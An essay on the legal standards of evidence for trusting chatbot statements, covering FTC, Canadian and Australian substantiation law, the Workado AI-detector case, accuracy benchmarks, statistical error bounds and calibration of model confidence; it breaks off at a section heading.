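In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation* (2011) traces the requirement of a "reasonable basis" for advertising claims to the FTC's 1972 decision in Pfizer. According to Quimbee's summary, *In re Pfizer, Inc*, Pfizer had advertised that its product Un-Burn took the pain out of sunburn, and the FTC's staff argued that it had no scientific support for this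 claim. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the Duke Law Journal, emphasised that an advertiser who makes a claim without prior support breaks the law even if the product works.

The FTC (1984) explained the reasoning in a policy statement. Anyone who makes an objective claim about a product implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, and consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. An advertiser without a reasonable basis therefore misleads consumers about having one, even if the claim is true. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, such as "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that much. In other cases, the FTC considers six factors to decide how much support is reasonable. The FTC wrote these factors for advertisements, and the table applies them by analogy to two answers from an imaginary pharmacy's chatbot.

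| Factor | "We open at nine" | "You can take two more tablets tonight" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A simple fact about the shop | Medical advice that few customers can check |
| Product | A shop's opening hours | A painkiller that is dangerous in overdose |
| Consequences of a false claim | A wasted trip | Possible poisoning |
| Benefits of a true claim | The customer saves a phone call | The customer gets relief when no pharmacist is available |
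| Cost of developing support | A few minutes with the timetable | Many hours of pharmacists' time |
| Support that experts think reasonable | The current timetable | Tests across doses, ages and other medicines |

The high cost of testing and the value of a correct answer at midnight are reasons to require less evidence about the tablets, but the danger is a reason to require more. The FTC does not say how to weigh these factors, so a company cannot calculate in advance how much evidence it will need. For a question that could lead to poisoning, though, the FTC seems very unlikely to accept a cheap test because a proper one was expensive. The pharmacy could instead have the chatbot refer such questions to a person.

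Under the 1984 statement, evidence that an advertiser gathers after making a claim also cannot replace the prior support. Because of such evidence, the FTC may decide not to bring a case, or may impose a narrower order. The evidence may also help to show that the earlier support was better than it looked. Suppose an airline tests its chatbot on 50 refund questions in October, and a passenger gets a wrong answer in November. In December the airline puts 1,000 more questions to the same version and gets a similar error rate. Under the FTC's approach, the airline could use the December results to answer the complaint that 50 questions were too few to trust. If it had not run the October test, the December results could not serve as the prior support.

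According to Advertising Law Updates' *Do You Have a "Reasonable Basis" For Your Advertising Claims*, the FTC must prove in court that the advertiser lacked a reasonable basis. In practice, the FTC can first demand the advertiser's evidence and then explain what is wrong with it, which is much easier than proving that no evidence exists. A private customer has no power to demand that evidence before suing.

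The same article describes how the FTC did this in 2022 in a case about insulating paint. The seller, F&G, claimed an insulation value above 30 for a paint whose real value was less than one. It had never tested the paint and relied on figures from the inventor. It also pointed out that customers rarely complained. A federal court in Georgia accepted neither as a reasonable basis and ruled for the FTC without a trial. The absence of complaints would be even weaker evidence for a chatbot, because a customer who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong.

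### The AI detector that was 98 per cent accurate

The FTC has applied the doctrine to a claim about an AI system's accuracy. Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98 per cent accurate and said it had trained it on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

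The students had also published their test results, and these were Workado's only evidence. The 98.3 per cent figure came from tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and on non-academic text the students reported at best 74.5 per cent accuracy. The model recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on the kind of writing its customers submitted, or on text from the other AI systems named in its advertisements, such as Claude and GPT-4.

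The FTC's press release called 53 per cent the tool's accuracy on general content, but that figure is the detection rate for AI-written text alone. If the 53.2 per cent detection rate and the 74.5 per cent overall accuracy came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96 per cent of the human texts correctly, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. Such a tool would rarely flag an honest student's essay but would miss nearly half of the AI-written ones. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference even if it were correct, and which rate matters depends on what the customer wants to know.

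Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. It paid no penalty because the FTC cannot obtain one for a first violation of this law, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). The FTC's final order of August 2025 still shows what evidence the agency wants. Workado may not claim that a detector is effective unless it has and relies on "competent and reliable evidence", both when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

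The order also lists the records that Workado must keep. They include:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing it;
- the test data and where they came from;
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test;
- the reasons why the test data suit the expected uses;
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results;
- any evidence that calls the claim into question, including customer complaints.

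Two campaign groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, saying the order was already adequate. A company's own tests can therefore be enough in principle.

The order covers Workado's claims about the tool, not the tool's verdicts on particular essays. But the only published evidence for those verdicts was the same set of tests behind the advertisement, and they could hardly support the verdicts if they were inadequate for the advertisement.

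### Canada's adequate and proper test

Canada's law is stricter than the American one in two ways. Section 74.01(1)(b) of the Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985) bars a business from promoting a product with a claim about its performance, efficacy or length of life unless the claim rests on an "adequate and proper test". The business bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must be a test, whereas the American standard of a "reasonable basis" could cover other kinds of evidence.

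The Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, says that the business must run the test before making the claim, under controlled conditions that also reflect how people use the product. In its example, a business advertises a heat pump with a specific level of energy savings but has tested it only in Southern Ontario, where winters are mild. The business should not apply the result to the whole country. The Bureau also warns against relying on studies of similar products. A chatbot company that relies on tests of last year's model after replacing it would seem to be doing this.

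Chatr Wireless, a mobile phone company in the Rogers telecommunications group, advertised "fewer dropped calls" than its new competitors. York University's *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Chatr Wireless Inc* (2014) recounts that an Ontario court found no false or misleading claim, and later tests had supported what Chatr said. Chatr had still broken the law, because in some cities it had not tested its network against the competitors' before advertising.

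Chatr mainly argued that it did not need to test its claim, because its network's technology was bound to perform better. The court rejected this argument, along with a due diligence defence that would have spared Chatr any penalty. Chatr could have tested the claim beforehand but chose not to. An article on Mondaq quotes an internal document, according to which the launch claim would rest on "results inferred from technological fact". The document hurt Chatr's case because it recorded a plan to advertise before testing.

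The court ordered Chatr to pay C$500,000. The authorities had asked for C$5 million to C$7 million, and Osler (2014) reports that the court said a penalty of that size might have been justified if the claim had been false. Later proof of the claim therefore reduced the penalty but did not excuse the breach. The court penalised the true claim because Chatr had exposed the market to the risk that it was false.

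An AI company might similarly argue that its chatbot must be reliable because it runs on the best model available. In Canada this would be a poor defence of an advertisement for the chatbot. The rule might also apply to what the chatbot says. If a retailer's chatbot tells a shopper that a heat pump will halve their heating bill, that is a performance claim meant to sell the product. The Act covers representations made "by any means whatever", but they must be made to the public, and it is uncertain whether a private conversation with one shopper qualifies.

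### Australia's rule for predictions

Section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law applies only to statements about the future. Under the text in Australian Competition Law's *Misleading representations with respect to future matters* (2010), a prediction or promise is misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it. The speaker is presumed to have had none unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. Such evidence does not by itself establish reasonable grounds, but the section places no onus on anyone to prove them, so the speaker's burden is only evidential.

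Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that a refund will arrive within ten days, and it takes three months. If the airline produces no evidence that it had reasonable grounds for the statement, the law treats the statement as misleading. If it produces a table showing that most refunds in the previous quarter took eight days, the passenger has to persuade the court that the table did not provide reasonable grounds, perhaps because a strike had already begun. The rule would not apply if the chatbot had misinformed the passenger about the airline's existing refund policy, because that is a statement about the present.

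The limit to future matters makes some sense, because a court cannot call a prediction false when someone makes it and so has to look at the grounds. The limit makes less sense for chatbots, because the company holds the test records whether the answer concerns next week or today.

| Law | Statements it covers | Who must prove what about the grounds | Can a true statement break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
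| England and Wales | False statements that lead to a contract | The speaker must prove reasonable ground and actual belief | No |
| United States (FTC) | Objective advertising claims | The FTC must prove that there was no reasonable basis | Yes |
| Canada | Promotional claims about performance, efficacy or length of life | The speaker must prove an adequate and proper test | Yes |
| Australia | Statements about the future | The speaker must produce some evidence, and the claimant must then prove that the grounds were not reasonable | Yes, if a groundless prediction comes true |

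The hypothetical rule for AI companies is closest to the English one, because it puts the legal burden on the company and does not require a particular kind of evidence.

### Relying on someone else's expertise

Howards relied on a directory, Tamms on a surveyor, F&G on an inventor, and Workado on some students' published results, but only Tamms satisfied a court. Most companies that deploy a chatbot will also have to rely on someone else, because another company built the model.

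Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 covers false statements in the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares or bonds to the public. The company has almost no defence. Its directors, and the underwriters who sell the securities, can escape liability by proving due diligence. For most of the document, they must prove that they made a reasonable investigation and then had reasonable ground to believe, and did believe, that the statements were true. For a part that an expert such as an auditor has certified, they don't have to investigate and need only prove that they did not believe, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that it was untrue. The expert is liable for that part unless the expert made a reasonable investigation.

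A federal court in New York applied these rules in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968). BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds in 1961 and went bankrupt the following year. Its registration statement contained errors in both the audited accounts and the rest of the document. The underwriters' lawyers had asked the company's managers sensible questions but had not checked the answers against the company's contracts. The court held that this was not a reasonable investigation, because investors depend on underwriters to verify what managers say and get no protection from underwriters who merely repeat it.

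The underwriters and outside directors succeeded in their defence over the audited accounts for 1960, because they had no reason to doubt the auditors. BarChris's treasurer could not use the same defence, since he knew facts that contradicted the accounts. The auditors failed to prove their own due diligence. The accountant who did their final review had accepted the managers' answers too easily.

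By analogy, a hotel that buys a chatbot should not treat the developer's published accuracy figures as equivalent to an auditor's certificate, because the developer is describing its own product, as BarChris's managers described their company. An outside evaluator who has tested the actual system and accepts liability for the report is much more like an auditor. But the hotel could not rely on that report if its own complaint log showed that the chatbot repeatedly made up room rates.

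A statute would have to explicitly allow small companies to rely on the developer's documents, and it should make the developer liable for them. Otherwise, F&G and Workado suggest that a seller who relies on someone else's results without checking them takes a serious risk.

### The tests these laws share

Five tests of evidence recur in these laws and cases, though no single law spells out all of them:

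- The timing test: the evidence existed before the statement.
- The reliance test: the people responsible for the statement actually used the evidence.
- The fit test: the evidence concerns the same kind of claim, about the same product, in the conditions in which people use it.
- The stakes test: the evidence is stronger where a false statement would do more harm.
- The own-files test: nothing in the company's own records gives good reason to doubt the evidence, or the company has dealt with the doubt.

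Timing is harder to judge for a chatbot than for a printed advertisement, because a chatbot makes a new statement with every answer and the system behind it may change from week to week. The Workado order requires the company to have evidence each time it repeats a claim, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Rogers Dodges Major Penalty For Failing To Test Performance Claims* advises technology companies to keep testing as their products develop. For a model's claims, the sensible reading is that the evidence must predate the answer and come from the version that gave it, or from one that the company can show behaves the same way. This reading goes beyond anything these courts have decided.

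The reliance test is harder to apply to a chatbot because English law requires the speaker to have believed the statement. If a court required belief in each sentence a chatbot generates, no company could use the defence. A court could instead ask whether the person who approved the chatbot for use had read the test results and concluded that answers of this kind would be right. A dated approval that cites the results would then be important evidence, while a thorough report that the research team never passed on would count for much less.

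Fit needs the least adjustment, because it depends on the logic of evidence and not on who is speaking. *Howard Marine* contains an example, though the court did not have to rule on it. Before the meeting in July, Ogdens' staff had twice telephoned O'Loughlin, and he told them that each barge could take 850 cubic metres. He was thinking of an earlier job at Felixstowe, where the barges carried silt at 1.24 tonnes per cubic metre, so that volume weighed 1,054 tonnes, about what a barge could safely hold. The Tyneside clay weighed two tonnes per cubic metre, so the same volume would have weighed 1,700 tonnes and sunk the barge. His experience was good evidence about silt, but it was dangerous to rely on it for clay. The same problem can arise with a general-purpose chatbot, which can move in a single conversation from a subject its developer has tested to one nobody has tested, while sounding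 just as confident.

Only the FTC's six factors explicitly make the evidence required depend on how much harm a false claim could do. Bridge said that liability under the English Act does not depend on a duty of care that varies with the circumstances. Still, it would be strange to accept the same evidence for claims about opening hours and claims about drug doses. Because one system may answer both kinds of question, a company would have to group questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do before deciding how thoroughly to test each group.

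The scope of the own-files test is uncertain. Bridge's reasoning depended on O'Loughlin having personally seen the right figure. Lord Justice Shaw, who agreed with him, also found Howards negligent, because O'Loughlin only needed to read documents the company held. A large AI developer may have thousands of staff and millions of recorded conversations, so it matters a great deal whether the test covers what the responsible managers knew or everything the company held. The Workado order avoids the question by requiring the company to keep contrary evidence, including complaints.

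Some contrary evidence is also inevitable. If a company's tests found that its chatbot was 99 per cent accurate, and the chatbot has given 100,000 answers, the company should expect about 1,000 errors. A thousand complaints spread across many subjects would be consistent with the tests. But suppose 400 of them concern bereavement fares, the subject of 2,000 of the answers. If those complaints are justified, the error rate on bereavement fares is at least 20 per cent, and the company no longer has reasonable grounds to trust the chatbot's next answer about those fares.

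## Accuracy tests: from an error rate to trust in one statement

A company that has to show its grounds for trusting its model will probably start with an accuracy test. Testers ask the model factual questions, compare its replies with reference answers and calculate an error rate, such as two wrong answers in 100. But the court has to decide about one answer to one customer, and a low error rate can be weak evidence for trusting that answer.

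### How an accuracy test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. An AI agent wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has one short answer. For example, the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The model under test has no search tool or documents and is told to answer only if it is confident. A separate AI model grades the answers. It should mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that admits to not knowing as not attempted.

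Most tests reward guessing, because a guess may be right and "I don't know" earns nothing. AA-Omniscience takes off a point for each wrong answer. If a model gives c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers and leaves a questions unattempted, then

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the correct answers, which makes it higher than the share of all answers that are wrong. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model. The model answered 67.2 per cent of the questions correctly. It got 72.6 per cent of the rest wrong, which is about 24 per cent of all the questions. Since it attempted 93.4 per cent of the questions, roughly one attempt in four was wrong.

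The best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 by the start of November 2026. The later score is on a harder version of the test, from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives both models' net scores, Fable's accuracy and Gemini's hallucination rate. The other figures in the table are approximations from the two formulas, and the last row ignores partially correct answers.

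| | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Correct, of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 7% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list, but on these questions a user had much better reason to believe an answer from Gemini 4 Carbon. A customer who has already received an answer needs the last row, and a company that cited only its model's accuracy would omit it.

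Even the same model can get different scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the scale above, for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The September figures from Artificial Analysis work out at about 43 for Fable 5.1. The scores may differ partly because Anthropic used only the published questions, and partly because of the safeguards. Fable's safeguards can pass a question to a less capable model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9 per cent of the questions when it tested the previous version, Fable 5. Customers get the output of the whole system, so the company needs to test that system with the safeguards its customers have.

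Some tests don't give a usable error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates are far higher than in normal use, because it chose conversations likely to cause errors. The test is good evidence that Astra is more accurate than Sol, but it can't show how often Astra is wrong in normal use.

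### Answers from memory and from documents

An airline's chatbot should answer fare questions from the airline's own documents, not from what the model learned in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite from Google researchers, tests answering from documents and answering from memory separately. In the memory test, the model answers questions about facts that appear in Wikipedia, without using search. The document test extends *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) and checks whether a long answer sticks to the text supplied with the question.

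| Model, December 2025 | From memory | With web search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so scores are best compared between models in the same column. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled less than half as many facts as Gemini 3 Pro but did equally well with documents. These models are a year old, and scores have risen since. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) put the leader in March 2026 at 78.9 per cent from memory and 85.6 per cent with search. A newer model can still recall facts well without being as good with documents, so a high memory score is the wrong evidence for an airline to use in defending a fare answer.

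If the airline's fare document is out of date, a chatbot that repeats it faithfully will get a good document score but mislead the customer. The airline therefore also needs a record that someone kept the document correct.

### Faults in the test itself

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions that became an industry standard. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) checked it in *SimpleQA Verified* and found wrong reference answers and much repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. At one stage they removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, almost 12 per cent, because the answers were ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

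Their corrections changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, although the model itself had not changed. It scored 54.0 per cent before they removed those 145 questions and set acceptable ranges for numerical answers, and 58.4 per cent afterwards. They then dropped some questions that all the leading models could answer, to leave room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6 per cent. Dropping those questions is reasonable for comparing models, but it means that the score does not estimate how often the model is wrong when ordinary people ask ordinary questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.1 per cent on the revised test by December 2025.

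AI graders make mistakes too. For the image questions in the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues compared their grader with human raters. The grader flagged 78 per cent of the responses in which people had found a contradiction, and people agreed with only 63 per cent of the contradictions it reported. A company that relies on an AI grader should have people check a sample of its grades, including those for responses it passed.

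Test questions can also leak into training data. Models learn from text on the web, which can include a public benchmark's questions and answers, so a model may remember them. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models did several percentage points worse on the new problems, although the strongest hardly changed. The usual protection is to keep some questions secret, as FACTS does with about half of its memory questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions across 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so leaks do not seem to have inflated scores on that benchmark much overall, though an individual model's score could still be inflated.

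A deployer can cause the same problem on a small scale. If an airline's staff test the chatbot on 200 refund questions, paste the correct answers into its instructions and run the same questions again, the second result shows only that it can find the pasted answers, so they need new questions to test its accuracy.

SimpleQA is also limited because, as its 2024 paper acknowledges, nobody had shown that a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones. A customer who asks about a refund may get four paragraphs containing a dozen factual statements, and an error in any of them could cost money.

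### What a clean test can support

Suppose a company avoids all these faults. It takes a random sample of 3,000 questions that its customers ask, grades the answers correctly and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

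p = 3/n.

If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 tests, the statisticians' "rule of three" puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. A system with an error rate that high or higher would answer all 3,000 questions without a mistake at most about one time in 20. The company can fairly claim an error rate "under 0.1 per cent", but if its system gives ten million answers a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 false answers.

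The rule assumes that each question is a fresh test. In practice, questions come in groups. If a chatbot has misunderstood the bereavement policy, it will probably get several bereavement questions wrong, and if it has understood the policy, the tenth such question adds little. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For groups of m questions with a correlation of r between the results within a group,

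design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

With groups of ten and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 3,000 questions then give about as much information as 810 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 0.37 per cent.

| Tests without an error | Upper bound if independent | Upper bound in groups of ten | Falsehoods in ten million answers at the grouped bound |
|---|---|---|---|
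| 300 | 1% | 3.7% | 370,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.37% | 37,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.037% | 3,700 |

The company cannot get the correlation of 0.3 from a test without errors, because such a test contains no information about whether errors come in groups. It has to take the figure from earlier tests that did find errors, or assume one and defend it. With the same correlation, SimpleQA's 119 questions about Colombian municipalities would provide about as much information as three independent questions.

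Grading mistakes also weaken the bound. If the grader catches only 78 per cent of errors, 3,000 apparently clean and independent tests support a bound of only 0.13 per cent. Even with perfect grading, a single error raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. If the company then fixes that error and gets 3,000 clean results on a repeat of the test, the rule of three no longer applies, because the company has adjusted the system to those questions. The file should also include the first result.

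Before trusting a drug dose, a careful person would surely want more than even odds that the error rate is below the stated limit. The company only has to prove its case as more likely than not, but that standard applies only to the proof that it held its evidence. A lawyer might still argue that 95 per cent is therefore too strict. At 50 per cent, the rule becomes 0.7/n, and 3,000 clean tests would support "under 0.023 per cent".

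### Which group of answers counts

Suppose a user asks a general assistant which drug a little-known doctor of the 1920s helped to develop. Perhaps 1 per cent of all the assistant's answers are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of its medical answers and 25 per cent of its answers about little-known people. The reply belongs to all three groups. All three rates could be correct, yet they justify very different levels of trust in the reply. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and John Venn described it in the 1860s.

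The choice of comparison group has mattered in at least one American sentencing case. Customs officers at a New York airport caught Charles Shonubi with heroin, and the court had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. The trial judge relied partly on the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. In 1997 the appeals court rejected the estimate because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi. Philosophers later pointed out that he was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and that an estimate based on other toll collectors would have been about zero.

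A common answer, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The difficulty is that data run out as the class narrows. Of 3,000 test questions, 300 might be medical and six might concern little-known doctors. Six correct answers out of six are compatible with an error rate as high as 39 per cent, on the same 95 per cent standard. (The rule of three is too rough for so few tests, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

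A company that is free to choose the class will pick the one that makes its system look best, usually a broad one full of easy questions. A court should instead require the company to divide the answers by any feature that it knew, or could easily have found out, makes errors more likely. One such feature is the subject. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different developers led in their six fields, so the best model overall may not be the best on law. Another is whether the answer came from memory or from a document. The model's own confidence may be a third, if tests show that it is informative. If the company has too few tests in a class that it knows to be risky, it doesn't have grounds to trust the answers in that class, whatever its overall score.

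### Whether a rate can justify belief in one statement

Some lawyers and philosophers would still object that a rate, however good, is the wrong kind of evidence about a single case. Their standard example is *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts case. A bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car one night. She could not identify the bus, but Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to let a jury find for her, even if the odds somewhat favoured her.

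L. Jonathan Cohen gave a sharper version of the problem in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. If the organiser sues a spectator picked at random, it is more likely than not, with a probability of 50.1 per cent, that this person didn't pay. By the same reasoning, the organiser could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. Most people think the organiser should lose, yet they would accept an eyewitness who is right only 80 per cent of the time.

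Several philosophers have tried to explain the difference. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that good evidence must be causally connected to the fact in dispute. The bus's colour causes what an eyewitness reports, but a company's share of the bus traffic has no such link with this accident. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that we want evidence that is sensitive to the truth. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the eyewitness would probably have described it differently, but the share of the traffic would have been the same. They also argued, on practical grounds, that people have less reason to obey the law if they will lose on the statistics whatever they do.

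The main reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. We trust eyewitnesses because they are usually right, and courts accept DNA matches, whose strength is expressed as a probability. Courts have sometimes also accepted market shares. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the drug that harmed her. California's Supreme Court let her seek damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market.

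An accuracy test is better evidence than the traffic share because it measures the process that produced the disputed statement. In this respect, it is like knowing how often a particular eyewitness is right. The practical objection is also much weaker here, since a company can lower its error rate by improving its system. But the test record would be the same even if the disputed statement were false.

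A log of how the system produced the answer can supply part of the missing evidence. Suppose the log shows that the chatbot opened the airline's current fare page and repeated the 90-day deadline listed there. If the deadline had been 60 days, the page would have listed that instead, and the chatbot would probably have answered differently. When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no such record. If the law required evidence about the individual answer, a company could hardly ever defend an answer from memory.

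That seems too strict for most questions. People sensibly act on medical tests with known error rates, and an error rate for the right class of statements should be enough for an answer about opening hours or the capital of Peru. Relying on a rate seems much harder to justify when the statement accuses a named person of a crime, as ChatGPT's did in the Walters case. If 99.9 per cent of a system's accusations are correct and it makes 10,000 of them, it accuses ten innocent people, and its accuracy in the other cases does not help them. A statute could reasonably require a source for each such accusation as well as a low error rate.

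### Proposed Rule 707

American rule-makers have been considering how to test the reliability of machine output offered as evidence in court. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that calls an expert witness must show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. A party could avoid that check by presenting a machine's output without an expert. Law360 gives the example of software that assesses whether two works are substantially similar. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the machine's output. It would exempt "the output of basic scientific instruments", so a thermometer reading would not have to meet them.

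According to Stone, in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts or data, that reliable principles and methods produced it, and that it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts. A benchmark score could help show that the methods are reliable, but showing a reliable application to the facts of the case also requires evidence about the particular output.

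The rule is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Standing Committee, which supervises the process, sent the proposal back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn.

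Critics object to the rule for different reasons. The American Bar Association called it redundant, and Williams explains in the Proskauer article that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, thought the rule was too broad. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) raised a more basic objection, that judges should not have to translate standards for human experts into standards for models and algorithms. A lawyer can ask an expert in court how she applied her method to the case, but a model's account of its own reasoning is not reliable enough to replace her answer. A rule for machines would therefore have to specify which records could replace it.

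## Calibration results

An accuracy test gives one error rate for a whole group of answers. If a chatbot is right 80 times in 100, that rate does not help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones, but a confidence score attached to each answer might. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers given at 70 per cent confidence are correct. Statisticians judge weather forecasters by the same standard, under which it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain.

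### Measuring calibration

Suppose an airline puts 100 refund questions to its chatbot and records a confidence for each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% | none |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration appears as a diagonal line. The point for 90 per cent confidence falls below that line, so the chatbot is overconfident at that level.

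The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each confidence band:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. The airline's result is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

The Brier score does without bands. It compares each confidence p with the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

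Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. The 40 right answers given at 90 per cent confidence contribute 0.01 each, the 10 wrong answers at that confidence contribute 0.81 each, and the 50 answers given at 50 per cent contribute 0.25 each, so the average score is 0.21.

The expected calibration error can improve while the Brier score gets worse. The chatbot is right 65 per cent of the time overall, so if it attached 65 per cent to every answer, its expected calibration error would fall to zero. The scores would then be useless for picking out the wrong answers, and the Brier score would worsen to about 0.23. The expected calibration error also depends on where the tester draws the bands. A company that reports only this figure has left out the table behind it, which a court would most want to see.

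### How well calibrated models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 how confident they were in their answers. Their average confidence was 88 per cent, but only 79 per cent of the answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was correct to within a year. The average estimate was 34.2 per cent, but the chance according to American life tables was 9.6 per cent. A company that measures calibration only on easy questions could therefore conclude that its chatbot is underconfident and miss its overconfidence on hard ones.

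Results also vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25 per cent confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, at 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A deployer that chooses the small, cheap model in a family can't rely on the calibration results of the large one.

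In August 2026 ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, and estimated its chance of solving each. It was supposed to list only problems it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) compared the estimates with the results on the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open.

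| Estimated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's average estimate was 61.7 per cent, but it solved nine of the 87 problems, or 10.3 per cent. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by estimating 50 per cent every time. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, because the model solved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75 per cent or higher and only 5 of the other 70. These figures do not carry over to an airline, because predicting success on unsolved mathematics is very different from answering a question about refunds. If the same pattern occurred there, as it easily could, the airline could use the scores to decide which answers to check first, but not as probabilities to show customers.

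### Where a confidence score comes from

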